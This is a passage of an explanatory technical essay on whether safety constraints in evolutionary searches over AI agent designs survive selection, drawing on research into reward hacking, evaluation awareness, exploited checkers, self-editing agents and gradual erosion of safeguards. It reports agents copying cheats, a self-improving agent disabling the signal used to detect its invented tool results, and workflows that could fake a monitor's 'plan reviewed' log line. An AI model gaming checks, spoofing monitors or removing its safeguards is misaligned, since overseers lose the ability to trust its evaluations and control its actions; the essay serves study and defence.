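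Prompt edits also had large effects. When the prompt included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated while the record was still empty, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. The sentence doesn't permit cheating, and someone reading a list of mutations could easily take it for a helpful clarification.

One of the experiments added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. The running example could have the same weakness if a mutation sends rejected plans back to the Planner as feedback. The Reviewer would still check plans before they reach the Executor, but it would get more bad ones, and even a reviewer that misses only one in 172 will miss more as the number grows.

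Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The record may also have spread cheating partly by showing agents code that worked. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Cheating also depended on the underlying model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The result therefore doesn't apply to every team of agents, but researchers can't tell which teams it applies to by testing one agent alone.

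### A Reviewer that never sees the plan

In the cases so far, the specification left out something that mattered. It can also mention the right safeguard and still fail to describe what the safeguard is for. Return to the second parent in the crossover example:

PROBLEM → Reviewer → Planner → Executor → RETURN

The design complies, but the Planner writes its plan after the review. In the earlier disk-space example, the Reviewer would correctly judge the request harmless, and the Planner could still tell the Executor to delete the company's backups. The checker, the translation and the Reviewer's judgement would all be sound. The engineers wanted a review of the plan, but they wrote a constraint that a review of the request also satisfies.

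They can tighten the constraint, but each version leaves another way for things to go wrong.

| Constraint | Failure it still allows |
|---|---|
| Every path to the Executor contains a Reviewer | the Reviewer reads only the request |
| Every path from the Planner to the Executor contains a Reviewer | a later node rewrites the approved plan |
| The Executor runs only the exact text that the Reviewer approved | the plan runs a script whose contents change after approval |
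| The text and every file it refers to stay unchanged after approval | the Reviewer approves a harmful plan |

Every row removes a class of failures, so the work is worthwhile. But somebody has to think of a failure before writing a constraint against it. The last failure also depends on the Reviewer's judgement, and no such constraint can guarantee that the Reviewer judges well.

### Why tests may not settle the question

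If nobody can prove that compliance implies safety, engineers can test how compliant designs behave. This works only if agents behave the same way in tests as in use, and recent models often recognise tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's warning, in its 2026 risk report, that this recognition could make behavioural evaluations weaker evidence. Anthropic also considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

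Anthropic has tried to measure the problem by examining the internal activity of its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. In 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judging model linked a concrete choice Mythos made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of this awareness's effect on behaviour.

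An agent's ability to recognise tests could considerably weaken a safety threshold. By the formula given earlier, 299 tests without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 1%. Suppose the agent recognises 43% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, whatever it would do in real use. Only about 170 tests are then informative, and the limit rises to about 1.7%. Even this is optimistic if the agent is best at recognising the tests with the most dangerous tasks, which matter most. Searches over agent designs are especially exposed to this problem because safe testing requires simulated tools, and a simulation can contain many clues that it is a test.

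Monitoring agents in use can supply some of the missing evidence. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. It also reports that developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

Structural constraints don't have this weakness, because a program can check them without running the agent. But how much safety they provide is uncertain.

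### Proving safety with a model of the world

A more ambitious approach is to prove that the agent's actions have acceptable effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this approach in three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is out of reach, the proof can give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

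In the running example, the specification might require that the backups still exist after every run. It would no longer mention a Reviewer. The world model would describe what each command does to the file system, and the verifier would have to show that no plan the Executor accepts can remove the backups. The design with the misplaced Reviewer would fail verification unless some other part protected the backups.

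This lets a program check much of premise 4, but the guarantee now depends on the world model. If the model omits a scheduled job that deletes old files whenever the agent changes a certain setting, that job can delete the backups even though the proof is correct.

Andrew Dickson made a more general form of this objection the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the physical world only as far as the model and the measurements fed into it are accurate. Dickson argues that nobody has a precise enough model for many of the threats people worry about most, such as those involving biology or human behaviour, and improving the verifier doesn't fix that.

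Defenders of the programme can reply that a world model can be inexact but cautious, allowing for every outcome that might follow an action, and that a monitor can switch the system to a simple fallback when events differ from the model's predictions. Engineers already rely on approximate models when they certify aircraft and bridges. A stated assumption about the world is also easier to criticise than an unstated hope that a Reviewer will help.

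Each side's argument is stronger in some domains than in others. A file system follows documented rules, so people can realistically build a useful model of which commands delete which files. Proving that an email won't mislead its reader would require a model of the reader, and nobody has one good enough for that.

### Where compliance comes close to safety

Premise 4 can be nearly true when an agent has a narrow job and its engineers can list the hazards. Suppose a disk-cleaning agent's only tool moves files from one temporary directory to a holding area. The tool can't touch anything else, and a person can restore any file for 30 days. The few remaining hazards are that the agent might move a file that a running program needs or fill the holding area. Limits on which files it can move, and how many, would deal with most of that. A bad plan could still cause an interruption, but it couldn't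 destroy the backups.

This specification is much stronger than a rule that requires a Reviewer, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. If the agent has no tool that can delete a backup, the backups are safe from it whether the model is careless, confused or imitating a cheating teammate, provided that its tools work as described. A required review protects the backups only if the Reviewer catches the problem. Engineers who want compliance to be better evidence of safety can therefore start by limiting what the agent can do, and add Reviewers for the decisions that remain.

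Customer service is less clear-cut, but engineers can also write rules against many of its hazards, and a monitor like the one by Kamath and colleagues can block tool calls that would break those rules. The agent could still be rude or give bad advice, since no rule covers that. But eliminating unauthorised disclosures is valuable even if the company can't call the agent safe.

The argument is weakest for a general assistant with a command line and internet access. Such an agent can write and run new programs, install tools and contact other agents, so its engineers can't list in advance everything it might do, let alone decide which actions would be harmful.

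## How selection finds a checker's mistakes

The guarantees so far depend on a checker that never passes a non-compliant design. Suppose instead that the search can't alter the checker, but the checker misses 1% of the designs that violate the constraint. The search produces 2,000 offspring, of which 10% are violators. The expected number of violators that pass is

200 × 0.01 = 2,

and the probability that at least one passes is

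1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

If all 1,800 compliant offspring also pass, 2 of the 1,802 accepted designs are violators, or about 0.1%. A random sample of 50 accepted designs would contain a violator only about 5% of the time, so engineers who judged the checker by such a sample would probably conclude that it works well.

But a search returns the fittest design, not a random one. If violating the constraint raises fitness enough that every violator outscores every compliant design, the search returns a violator whenever at least one gets past the checker, which happens 87% of the time.

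The advantage will often be smaller than that. Suppose the scores of compliant designs follow a normal distribution, and the scores of violators follow the same distribution shifted upwards. The table shows how often the fittest accepted design is a violator.

| Advantage of violators, in standard deviations | Chance that the winner is a violator |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 49% |
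| so large that violators always win | 87% |

Searches over agent designs are usually much smaller. With 30 offspring and the same rates, three are violators, and the chance that at least one passes is 3%. However, a 1% miss rate is optimistic for a checker that relies on a language model's judgement. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three such checkers, tuned to spot faulty code for graphics chips, whose accuracy ranged from 73% to 82%. If a checker missed a fifth of violators, at least one of three would pass 49% of the time.

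Trying again after each rejection doesn't help. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that sample a model's answers until one passes a test. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but they don't make what passes any likelier to be right. If a share v of offspring are violators, the checker misses a share m of them, and it passes every compliant design, then the share of violators among accepted designs is

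vm / (vm + 1 − v).

With m = 0.01, this is 0.1% when a tenth of the offspring are violators and 8% when nine tenths are. Constraint-preserving operators are therefore useful even with a good checker, because they lower v. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) gives some practical support for this. It reports that language models exploited the scoring more often, and more subtly, when they could rewrite a whole file than when they could edit only marked parts of it.

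The miss rate also depends on what the checker is given. Stroebl and colleagues found that models that solved fewer programming problems on the first attempt had higher false-positive rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same correlation on extended versions of those problem sets and on contest problems. A miss rate measured with one designing model may not hold for another.

### Errors that repeat

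Suppose that the checker's misses are independent, so that each time it examines a violator it has a new 1% chance of passing it. A second check then reduces the expected number of violators from 2 to 0.02. The violators' offspring also have to pass. If each round replaces the whole population with newly checked offspring, a tournament between two designs can at most double the violators' share, and the checker then removes 99% of them. Their share falls about fiftyfold per round. (In a search that keeps old designs without rechecking them, a lucky violator can stay.)

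Now suppose that 1% of violators have a feature that always makes the checker miss the violation. For example, Xavier and colleagues' tool can mistake a model call for a human approval step because of the call's name. A design with such a feature passes every check, as does every descendant that keeps it. The 1% is then only the chance that a new violator has the feature. Once a violator has it and also has higher fitness, the violators' share can nearly double each round until they fill the population.

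Testing the checker once on a random set of violators gives a miss rate of about 1% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, engineers have to run the checker several times on the same designs, unless it is deterministic, in which case all its errors are repeatable.

A second checker adds more when its mistakes are independent of the first's. If two checkers independently miss 1% of the designs that violate a constraint, only 0.01% of those designs get past both. If both checkers are prompts to the same language model, they may overlook nearly the same designs, in which case the second adds almost nothing.

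### Searches that exploited their evaluators

Researchers in evolutionary computation knew about this problem long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, chosen from 90 submissions. Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind of surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. In one project, a system for repairing software produced programs that passed the tests without working properly. In others, simulated creatures used errors in the physics software to move. Because the collection contains only the best stories, it can't show how often this happens.

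In several of the accounts, researchers fixed one flaw and the search then found another. In a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the first results were physically impossible. The physicists corrected their model, and the search then found arrangements that broke a different physical law. In a search for ways to brake aircraft on a carrier deck, nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The researcher, Robert Feldt, became suspicious because the problem was supposed to be hard, and the solutions turned out to come from an arithmetic error in the simulator.

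A better-known case came in February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, low-level programs that run on NVIDIA's graphics chips. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported that language models translated more than 91% of 250 standard operations into working kernels, then made the kernels faster through evolutionary search, including crossover. Fitness was a kernel's speed, and the constraint was that its output had to match a trusted implementation's. Lange and colleagues reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 operations where the search succeeded, and more than 50 times on a few.

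An outside user tested the published kernels and found that the system had cheated. According to the company's amended report, a flaw in the evaluation code had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a fuller public statement, in which the company apologised, promised to revise its results, and said that the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. The company had already made the evaluation code more robust.

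In the revised paper, by Lange and colleagues, a newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from the same benchmark. When the researchers excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120 times, so a few of them could distort the average. For example, four kernels with speedups of 80 times would add 1.6 to it.

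A kernel that skips work is faster, just as an agent without a Reviewer may solve more tasks. In both cases, violating the constraint can improve a candidate's score, so selection favours violations that the checker misses.

More capable models may exploit a checker's mistakes more often. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) ran evolutionary searches for ways to pack circles into a square and found that more capable models exploited the scoring at higher rates. This result covers only one problem, but it is a reason to remeasure a checker's miss rate whenever the designing model changes.

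### Fresh tests, held-out checks and audits

Fresh tests catch violators that passed by luck. The earlier calculation, in which 100 tests without a failure put the 95% upper limit on a design's failure rate at about 3%, assumes that engineers chose the design before testing it. Suppose that 200 offspring each fail on 3% of inputs. Each has a 0.97^100 ≈ 4.8% chance of passing 100 tests, so on average nine or ten will pass. If these take another 100 newly drawn tests, on average about 0.5 will pass again.

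Fresh tests are less effective when behaviour can vary between runs. Lehman and colleagues include an account from Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from replicating faster. His program measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that replicated faster than their parents. After a while the replication rates rose anyway. The test inputs never changed, and the surviving organisms replicated quickly in the main environment but not on those inputs.

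Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but organisms that used their advantage only some of the time could still pass by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. The equivalent for agents is to monitor their actions in use as well as test them beforehand.

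A held-out check is a set of tests that the search never uses for selection. It corrects the winner's score, which is too high on average because the search picks the best of many noisy scores. If thirty designs each solve 80% of tasks and the search scores each on its own random sample of 128, the best score will average about 87%. The winner will still average 80% on held-out tasks. But if engineers keep trying new winners on the same held-out set until one does well, that winner's held-out score will also be too high on average, because they are then selecting on that set too.

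Held-out tests can also show whether a result depends on the conditions of the search. Lange and colleagues ran their optimised kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. Kernels for two simple operations became slower, while those for a more complex one kept their advantage. But held-out tests miss the same mistakes as the search's own tests if they measure the same thing. AgentBreeder's designs that refused almost everything would have kept their inflated safety scores on new harmful requests.

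In an audit, engineers examine how a design works instead of how it scores. They can examine only a few designs closely, and the fittest are the best ones to choose. In the search with 2,000 offspring, a random sample of ten accepted designs includes a violator about 1% of the time. If violators always outscore compliant designs, the ten fittest accepted designs include every violator that passed.

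Audits have changed published results. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a run in which the program from iteration 1,264 exploited the evaluation. The researchers discarded it and reported the program from iteration 1,073 instead. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search that produced fifty programs for managing a computer's cache, with apparent gains of 3% to 5.1% over a simple baseline. When the researchers read the code, they found that all fifty under-reported a cost that the evaluator did not verify, which explained part of the gains.

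Ishibashi and colleagues audit programs during the search. After a program gets its score, a second AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. A program that fails can't become a parent, so it can't pass the exploit on.

But audits miss things too. Sakana AI's researchers tested their best kernels on a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code before publishing, yet an outsider still found the flaw. And if engineers audit designs in ranked order until one passes, the audit becomes another checker that designs are selected for passing.

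### Limited risk and unlimited improvement

With a fixed miss rate, the expected number of false acceptances keeps growing as the search continues. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a system can go on improving forever while its total risk stays limited. At step n, the system proposes a change to itself, and a gate accepts or rejects it. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

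Σ δₙ < ∞ (limited total risk)

Σ TPRₙ = ∞ (unlimited total benefit).

A gate can meet the first condition by rejecting everything, or the second by accepting everything. To meet both, it has to become stricter over time while still accepting good changes.

Scrivens proves that a large class of gates can't do this. A classifier gate reduces each change to a list of features and decides from those. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, in the sense that any set of feature values that safe changes produce with positive probability is one that unsafe changes also produce with positive probability. It also requires that the two distributions not differ too much, as measured by a quantity called the Rényi divergence of order α. Then

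TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, where β = (α − 1)/α

and C depends on the divergence. A gate that lowers its false acceptances must therefore also lower the most it can accept of what is safe. If δₙ = 0, then TPRₙ = 0.

The theorem says that if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as c/n^p for some p > 1, and the divergence is finite for some order above p/(p − 1), then Σ TPRₙ is finite. For example, suppose that the features of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart. Taking α = 3 gives β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. If δₙ is at most 1/n², then

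Σ TPRₙ ≤ 2.72 · Σ n^(−4/3) ≈ 9.8.

Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average, however long the system ran.

The theorem has a gap, which Scrivens points out. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is still finite but the proof no longer works, and the best possible classifier might meet both conditions. A further theorem covers this case by limiting what a classifier can achieve in a finite number of steps. For N steps and a total risk of B, the expected number of safe changes accepted is at most

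U*(N, B) = N · TPR_NP(B/N),

where TPR_NP(δ) is the best true positive rate that any classifier can reach at false acceptance rate δ. For normal distributions Δ standard deviations apart, it equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ceiling keeps rising with N, but more slowly than any positive power of N.

Scrivens illustrates the ceiling with Δ = 1 and B = 1, and compares it with a verifier that accepts half of all safe changes and no unsafe ones. After a million steps, the classifier has accepted at most 87 safe changes and the verifier about 500,000. But this gap depends heavily on Δ. A checker that passes 1% of violators and 99% of compliant designs, much like the one at the start of this section, has Δ ≈ 4.65, and the table includes its ceiling.

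| Steps | Classifier, Δ = 1 | Classifier, Δ = 4.65 | Verifier that accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 99 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | about 8,200 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | about 460,000 | 500,000 |

A good classifier falls behind this verifier only after hundreds of thousands of steps. Scrivens reports separations of 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical control systems, where a classifier would do worse than in the first column. The relevant column for agents depends on the constraint.

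### The escape by verification

A gate that accepts only what it can prove safe has δₙ = 0 at every step, so its total risk is zero. If it also accepts a fixed share of safe changes, it meets both conditions. Scrivens's example is a controller with parameters θ₀ that stays at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. Suppose that changing the parameters by some amount moves its path by at most L times that amount. The gate then accepts θ only if

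‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

The path moves by less than m, so the controller can't hit anything.

Scrivens also tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 changes tested inside the permitted region were safe. The gate would reject all 100 changes tested outside it, although 92 of them were also safe. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value before the change, and Scrivens estimated L instead of proving it. The second condition counts accepted changes, not how much they help, so a gate could accept changes forever while the system stays within m/L of where it began.

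Most searches over agent designs don't meet the assumptions of the impossibility theorem. The theorem assumes an endless search over continuous parameters, while these searches run for tens of steps over graphs and text. Under a structural constraint, compliant and noncompliant designs also don't overlap, because either some path to the Executor avoids the Reviewer or none does. The dominance check correctly determines which is true for every graph. It is a verifier in Scrivens's sense, although it verifies compliance, not safety. Scrivens also makes an exception for systems that restrict changes to a safe region before they reach the gate, as constraint-preserving operators do.

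The assumptions fit better when a language model judges whether a Reviewer's prompt is still strict enough. Good and bad prompts can look alike to the judge, so their features overlap. The finite ceiling can then matter even in a short search. With 30 offspring, Δ = 1 and a total risk of 0.05, the gate would accept at most 0.8 compliant designs on average.

### Programs that can predict the gate

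In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) give a different impossibility result, which doesn't depend on probability. They treat agents as programs and assign each program p a true score J(p), which may be impossible to compute. A gate V(p, q) always finishes, and outputs 1 to replace p with q or 0 to keep p. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. They prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

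The proof needs only a very simple score: J is 1 if a program eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0. Now let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- If V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate is unsound.
- If V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate is incomplete.

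A standard theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

Weakening the task doesn't help. Moser and colleagues prove that no procedure can find just one improvement whenever a generator proposes any, even if it can read the generator's code, because the generator can propose a program that depends on the procedure's choice. A gate that decides at random and errs at most a third of the time fails as well, since an ordinary program could compute its acceptance probabilities and do the job already proved impossible. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to write a program that it misjudges, but such a program still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that uses input from a person.

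A gate can provide either guarantee without the other. One that accepts only proven improvements, as a verifier does, is sound, but it will miss infinitely many real improvements.

Both guarantees become possible again if the score counts only what a program does within T steps and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a time limit. The gate can then run every candidate and pick one that scores higher than the current program. The self-referential program fails here because running the gate takes more than T steps, so a candidate that tries to do so runs out of time and scores 0.

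Real searches over agent designs are normally in this limited setting, since they have time limits and a fixed number of offspring. They still meet some of the assumptions behind the impossibility theorem. Designs written in Python can in principle compute anything, and a language model that receives the checker's error messages can learn to predict its decisions. But a fixed specification about the graph avoids the problem, because whether a Reviewer comes before the Executor doesn't depend on what the program does when it runs. The theorem applies to broader questions, such as whether an offspring is safer than its parent on all inputs.

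### A rising test score and a falling true score

The limited setting restores the guarantees only for the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every update raises the score within the time limit and lowers the true score. There are 2k tasks. After i updates, the program solves i tasks quickly, solves 2k − 2i correctly but too late, and gets i wrong. With six tasks:

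| Updates | Solved in time | Solved too late | Wrong | Limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow success fast and turns another slow success into a failure. The gate can't detect the loss because it checks only the first T steps. This happens even though the gate applies its own standard without error and no program tries to deceive it.

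Searches over agent designs meet the assumptions of this result more easily than those of the impossibility theorems. The result assumes only a limited test, many rounds, and designs that can trade unmeasured performance for measured performance. For example, an agent that reviews every plan might run out of time on many tests. Offspring that review more hastily would then score higher, even though they do worse when given enough time. The result shows that such a decline is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

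A longer time limit would reveal the loss in this example. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit in most rounds, for speed, and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. It is still an open question how fast the two scores can diverge when the system adapts to that schedule.

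## When the search can change its own constraints

So far, nothing in the search could edit the specification or the code that enforces it. Some searches can, because operators and checkers are software too, and a language model that can rewrite an agent can also rewrite the program that improves the agent. How long a constraint lasts then depends on which files the search may write to. Applied to the running example, there are three arrangements:

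| Arrangement | What the search can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| External checker | the whole workflow | the program that checks every path to the Executor for a Reviewer |
| Protected safeguard | the rest of the workflow | the Reviewer and its prompt |
| Full access | the workflow, the Reviewer, the operators and the checker | nothing that enforces the constraint |

A system can also combine an external checker with a protected Reviewer.

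### Where the induction fails

A preservation theorem keeps the search inside the set S of compliant designs only if every round uses the same operator O and the same S. If the search can also edit its operators, each round produces a new design and a new operator:

(Gₜ₊₁, Oₜ₊₁) = Oₜ(Gₜ, Oₜ).

A proof about O₀ shows that G₁ complies. But O₁ produces G₂, and nobody has proved anything about O₁.

Suppose the deletion rule contains the condition that protects the last Reviewer. In one round, the search removes that condition, perhaps because it blocks many edits. The workflow hasn't changed, so it passes every check, and someone inspecting only the workflow would find nothing wrong. In the next round, the rule deletes the Reviewer.

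The induction works again under the stronger assumption that each operator preserves compliance and produces only operators that do the same. No general procedure can decide whether a new operator written in unrestricted Python meets this condition. A fixed external checker is much simpler because its guarantee holds for any operator. The search can then rewrite operators freely, as long as it cannot change the checker or the code that acts on the checker's result.

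A changing specification is harder to notice, because the induction can continue without guaranteeing the original constraint. Suppose S₀ requires a Reviewer on every path to the Executor, and an edit weakens this to S₁, which only requires a Reviewer somewhere in the workflow. Every design may satisfy the specification of its own round, so that Gₜ ∈ Sₜ for all t, even though G₁ can already bypass the Reviewer. If each new specification keeps all the old conditions, then Sₜ₊₁ ⊆ Sₜ, and every later design still satisfies S₀. Engineers can therefore let a search propose new constraints as long as it can't delete or reword the old ones.

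### Proof before every change

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, has full access to its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the machine can make a rewrite only after a proof searcher proves that it increases expected utility. The proof starts from axioms about the machine, its surroundings and its goal, and must account for everything the new code will do later, including further rewrites. This deals with the gap in the induction, since removing the condition from the deletion rule would need a proof that covers the consequences.

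However, the proof protects only what the utility function measures. If utility is the number of tasks solved, and the Reviewer causes more task failures than it prevents, the machine could prove that removing the Reviewer is an improvement. Because the machine accepts only proven improvements, it must also miss some real ones, a limit that Moser and colleagues established for sound gates.

In practice, useful proofs are unattainable. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. The tool may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the underlying model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive its effect.

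### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a benchmark. It starts with one coding agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each round, a parent agent from the archive reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. The program then tests the modified agent. After 80 rounds, the share of software-repair tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50%.

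To enter the archive, a new agent only has to compile and still be able to edit code, since otherwise it couldn't produce offspring. It can score below its parent, as happened twice in the ancestry of the best agent. Accepting lower-scoring agents helps the search escape local optima, but it also lets a design that has lost a safeguard stay in the archive and have descendants, even if the loss didn't raise its score.

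Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. They confined edits to the agent's own Python code, monitored the changes, and recorded each agent's full ancestry so they could go back to an earlier version. The agents could not change the code that maintains the archive and picks parents. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but they report that in a side experiment on invented tool results, one variant raised its score by disabling the signal used to detect them.

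The detector was out of the agent's reach, but the agent could edit the code that produced the detector's evidence. A checker is external only if its inputs are also outside the agent's control. In the running example, a monitor that looks for the line "plan reviewed" in a log written by the workflow would accept a workflow that writes the line and skips the review. The monitor should get the verdict directly from a Reviewer that runs outside the workflow.

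### An editable improvement procedure

The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine follows a fixed, handwritten prompt to look for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves this procedure into the editable program. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

These rewrites of the meta agent have a large effect. The researchers took hyperagents evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards, and used them to build graders for olympiad mathematics. The table shows the improvement in grading accuracy after 50 rounds with the meta agent frozen.

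| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median improvement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The evolved meta agents had acquired a memory and a record of which changes had worked. A preservation theorem for the original meta agent would not apply to these later agents, by the argument about operators above.

Even here, the evaluator, the test data, the underlying model and the number of rounds stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues give safety and the prevention of gaming among their reasons. In a further experiment, they let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. Average test performance was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the editable rule and 0.53 with a handwritten one, but with five runs each, the differences weren't statistically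 significant. So far, then, there is little evidence that letting the system edit this rule improves the results. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless name the evaluation process as something future versions could modify. An agent that could edit its evaluator could change what counts as an improvement, which is the case of the changing specification.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes two other systems that edit themselves while running. Gödel Agent replaces its own functions, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools in the middle of a task. A checker that examines designs only between rounds would miss these changes.

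### Safeguards as targets of selection

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safeguard inside an evolving design is subject to selection like any other part, so selection favours removing it if it lowers fitness, even if no agent decided to evade it. Ordinary security assumes that a system can't rewrite the mechanism that restrains it, and this assumption fails when one search can edit both the system and the mechanism. The paper considers the problem most severe when the code that makes the edits is also editable, and milder in systems such as AFlow, where people control the outer loop.

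Their second argument is that each generation may weaken a safeguard by an amount too small to trigger an alarm, until little of it is left after ten generations. Suppose a Reviewer catches 95% of harmful plans, each generation lowers this by 2 points, and the program tests parent and offspring on 100 harmful plans each. The difference between the two results has a standard error of about 3 points, so a one-sided test at the 5% level flags a 2-point drop only about one time in six. After ten generations the Reviewer catches 75%. Comparing it directly with the seed would reveal the decline more than 99% of the time, but a program that compares offspring only with their parents doesn't make that comparison.

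Both arguments are plausible, and the second is partly arithmetic. They show what can happen under selection but give little evidence of how often it does. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) lists reported declines in safety after changes to models, memory, tools and workflows. In one case, an agent that operates a computer through its screen completed 55.3% of unsafe tasks after evolving, up from 39.5%. Most such results compare an agent before and after evolving, so they don't establish that a safeguard eroded gradually or that selection was the cause. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that existing work doesn't show how common drift is when nobody is attacking the system. To measure this, researchers would need harmless candidate edits, a fixed set of safety tests, and records of both the edits the search kept and those it rejected.

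### Measuring the loss of overlapping safeguards

The closest thing to such a measurement is in *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026), which studied agents with four overlapping written safeguards. In one environment, the agent keeps login details for several people and must not use the wrong person's. One safeguard labels each note with its owner, and another tells the agent to check that the login belongs to the person asking. With the main model tested, either of these safeguards was enough on its own.

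This overlap hides losses. When one safeguard disappears, the other still prevents the harm, so tests of the offspring look fine. So and colleagues therefore measure the margin of a set of safeguards T, the smallest number of deletions that makes the agent unsafe:

m(T) = min |T \ T′| over all subsets T′ of T whose harm rate exceeds 5%.

The starting design has a margin of 2. Deleting one of the two strong safeguards lowers the margin to 1 but leaves the harm rate almost unchanged.

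They ran 411 improvement loops of eight generations, with various rules for accepting an edit. In 393 of them, every proposal was to delete a safeguard. When the safeguards had almost no effect on the score, a rule that accepted any offspring with a better result on 40 tasks accepted 48% of the deletions, mostly because of noise. Five of the six loops using this rule ended with an unsafe agent. A rule that required a statistically significant gain accepted 4% of the deletions, and none of its six loops produced one.

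The stricter rule stopped working when safeguards made the agent solve fewer tasks. In a second environment the agent had only three steps per task, and the same model solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Under the strict rule, 7 of 12 loops still became unsafe, because the test correctly detected real gains from removing safeguards. More test data made this worse, because measuring fitness more precisely let selection remove safeguards with smaller effects on performance. With a safeguard that reduced performance by 15 points, all six runs with 20 tasks per comparison stayed safe, while all six with 40 became unsafe.

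Losing a safety margin can also cause harm later, even if the design isn't edited again. One evolved design misused login details in 2.5% of runs with its original model and in 57.5% with a weaker one. An operator who switched to a cheaper model would have had no warning from the earlier tests.

These loops measure which proposed deletions an acceptance rule lets through, but not how often a search would propose one. In the other 18 loops, a language model was asked to make the design cheaper and could rewrite the text freely. It seldom deleted a safeguard outright, but seven of the ten accepted safety edits relaxed a check. Gradual weakening therefore occurs in at least one realistic setting, although the request for a cheaper design encouraged it.

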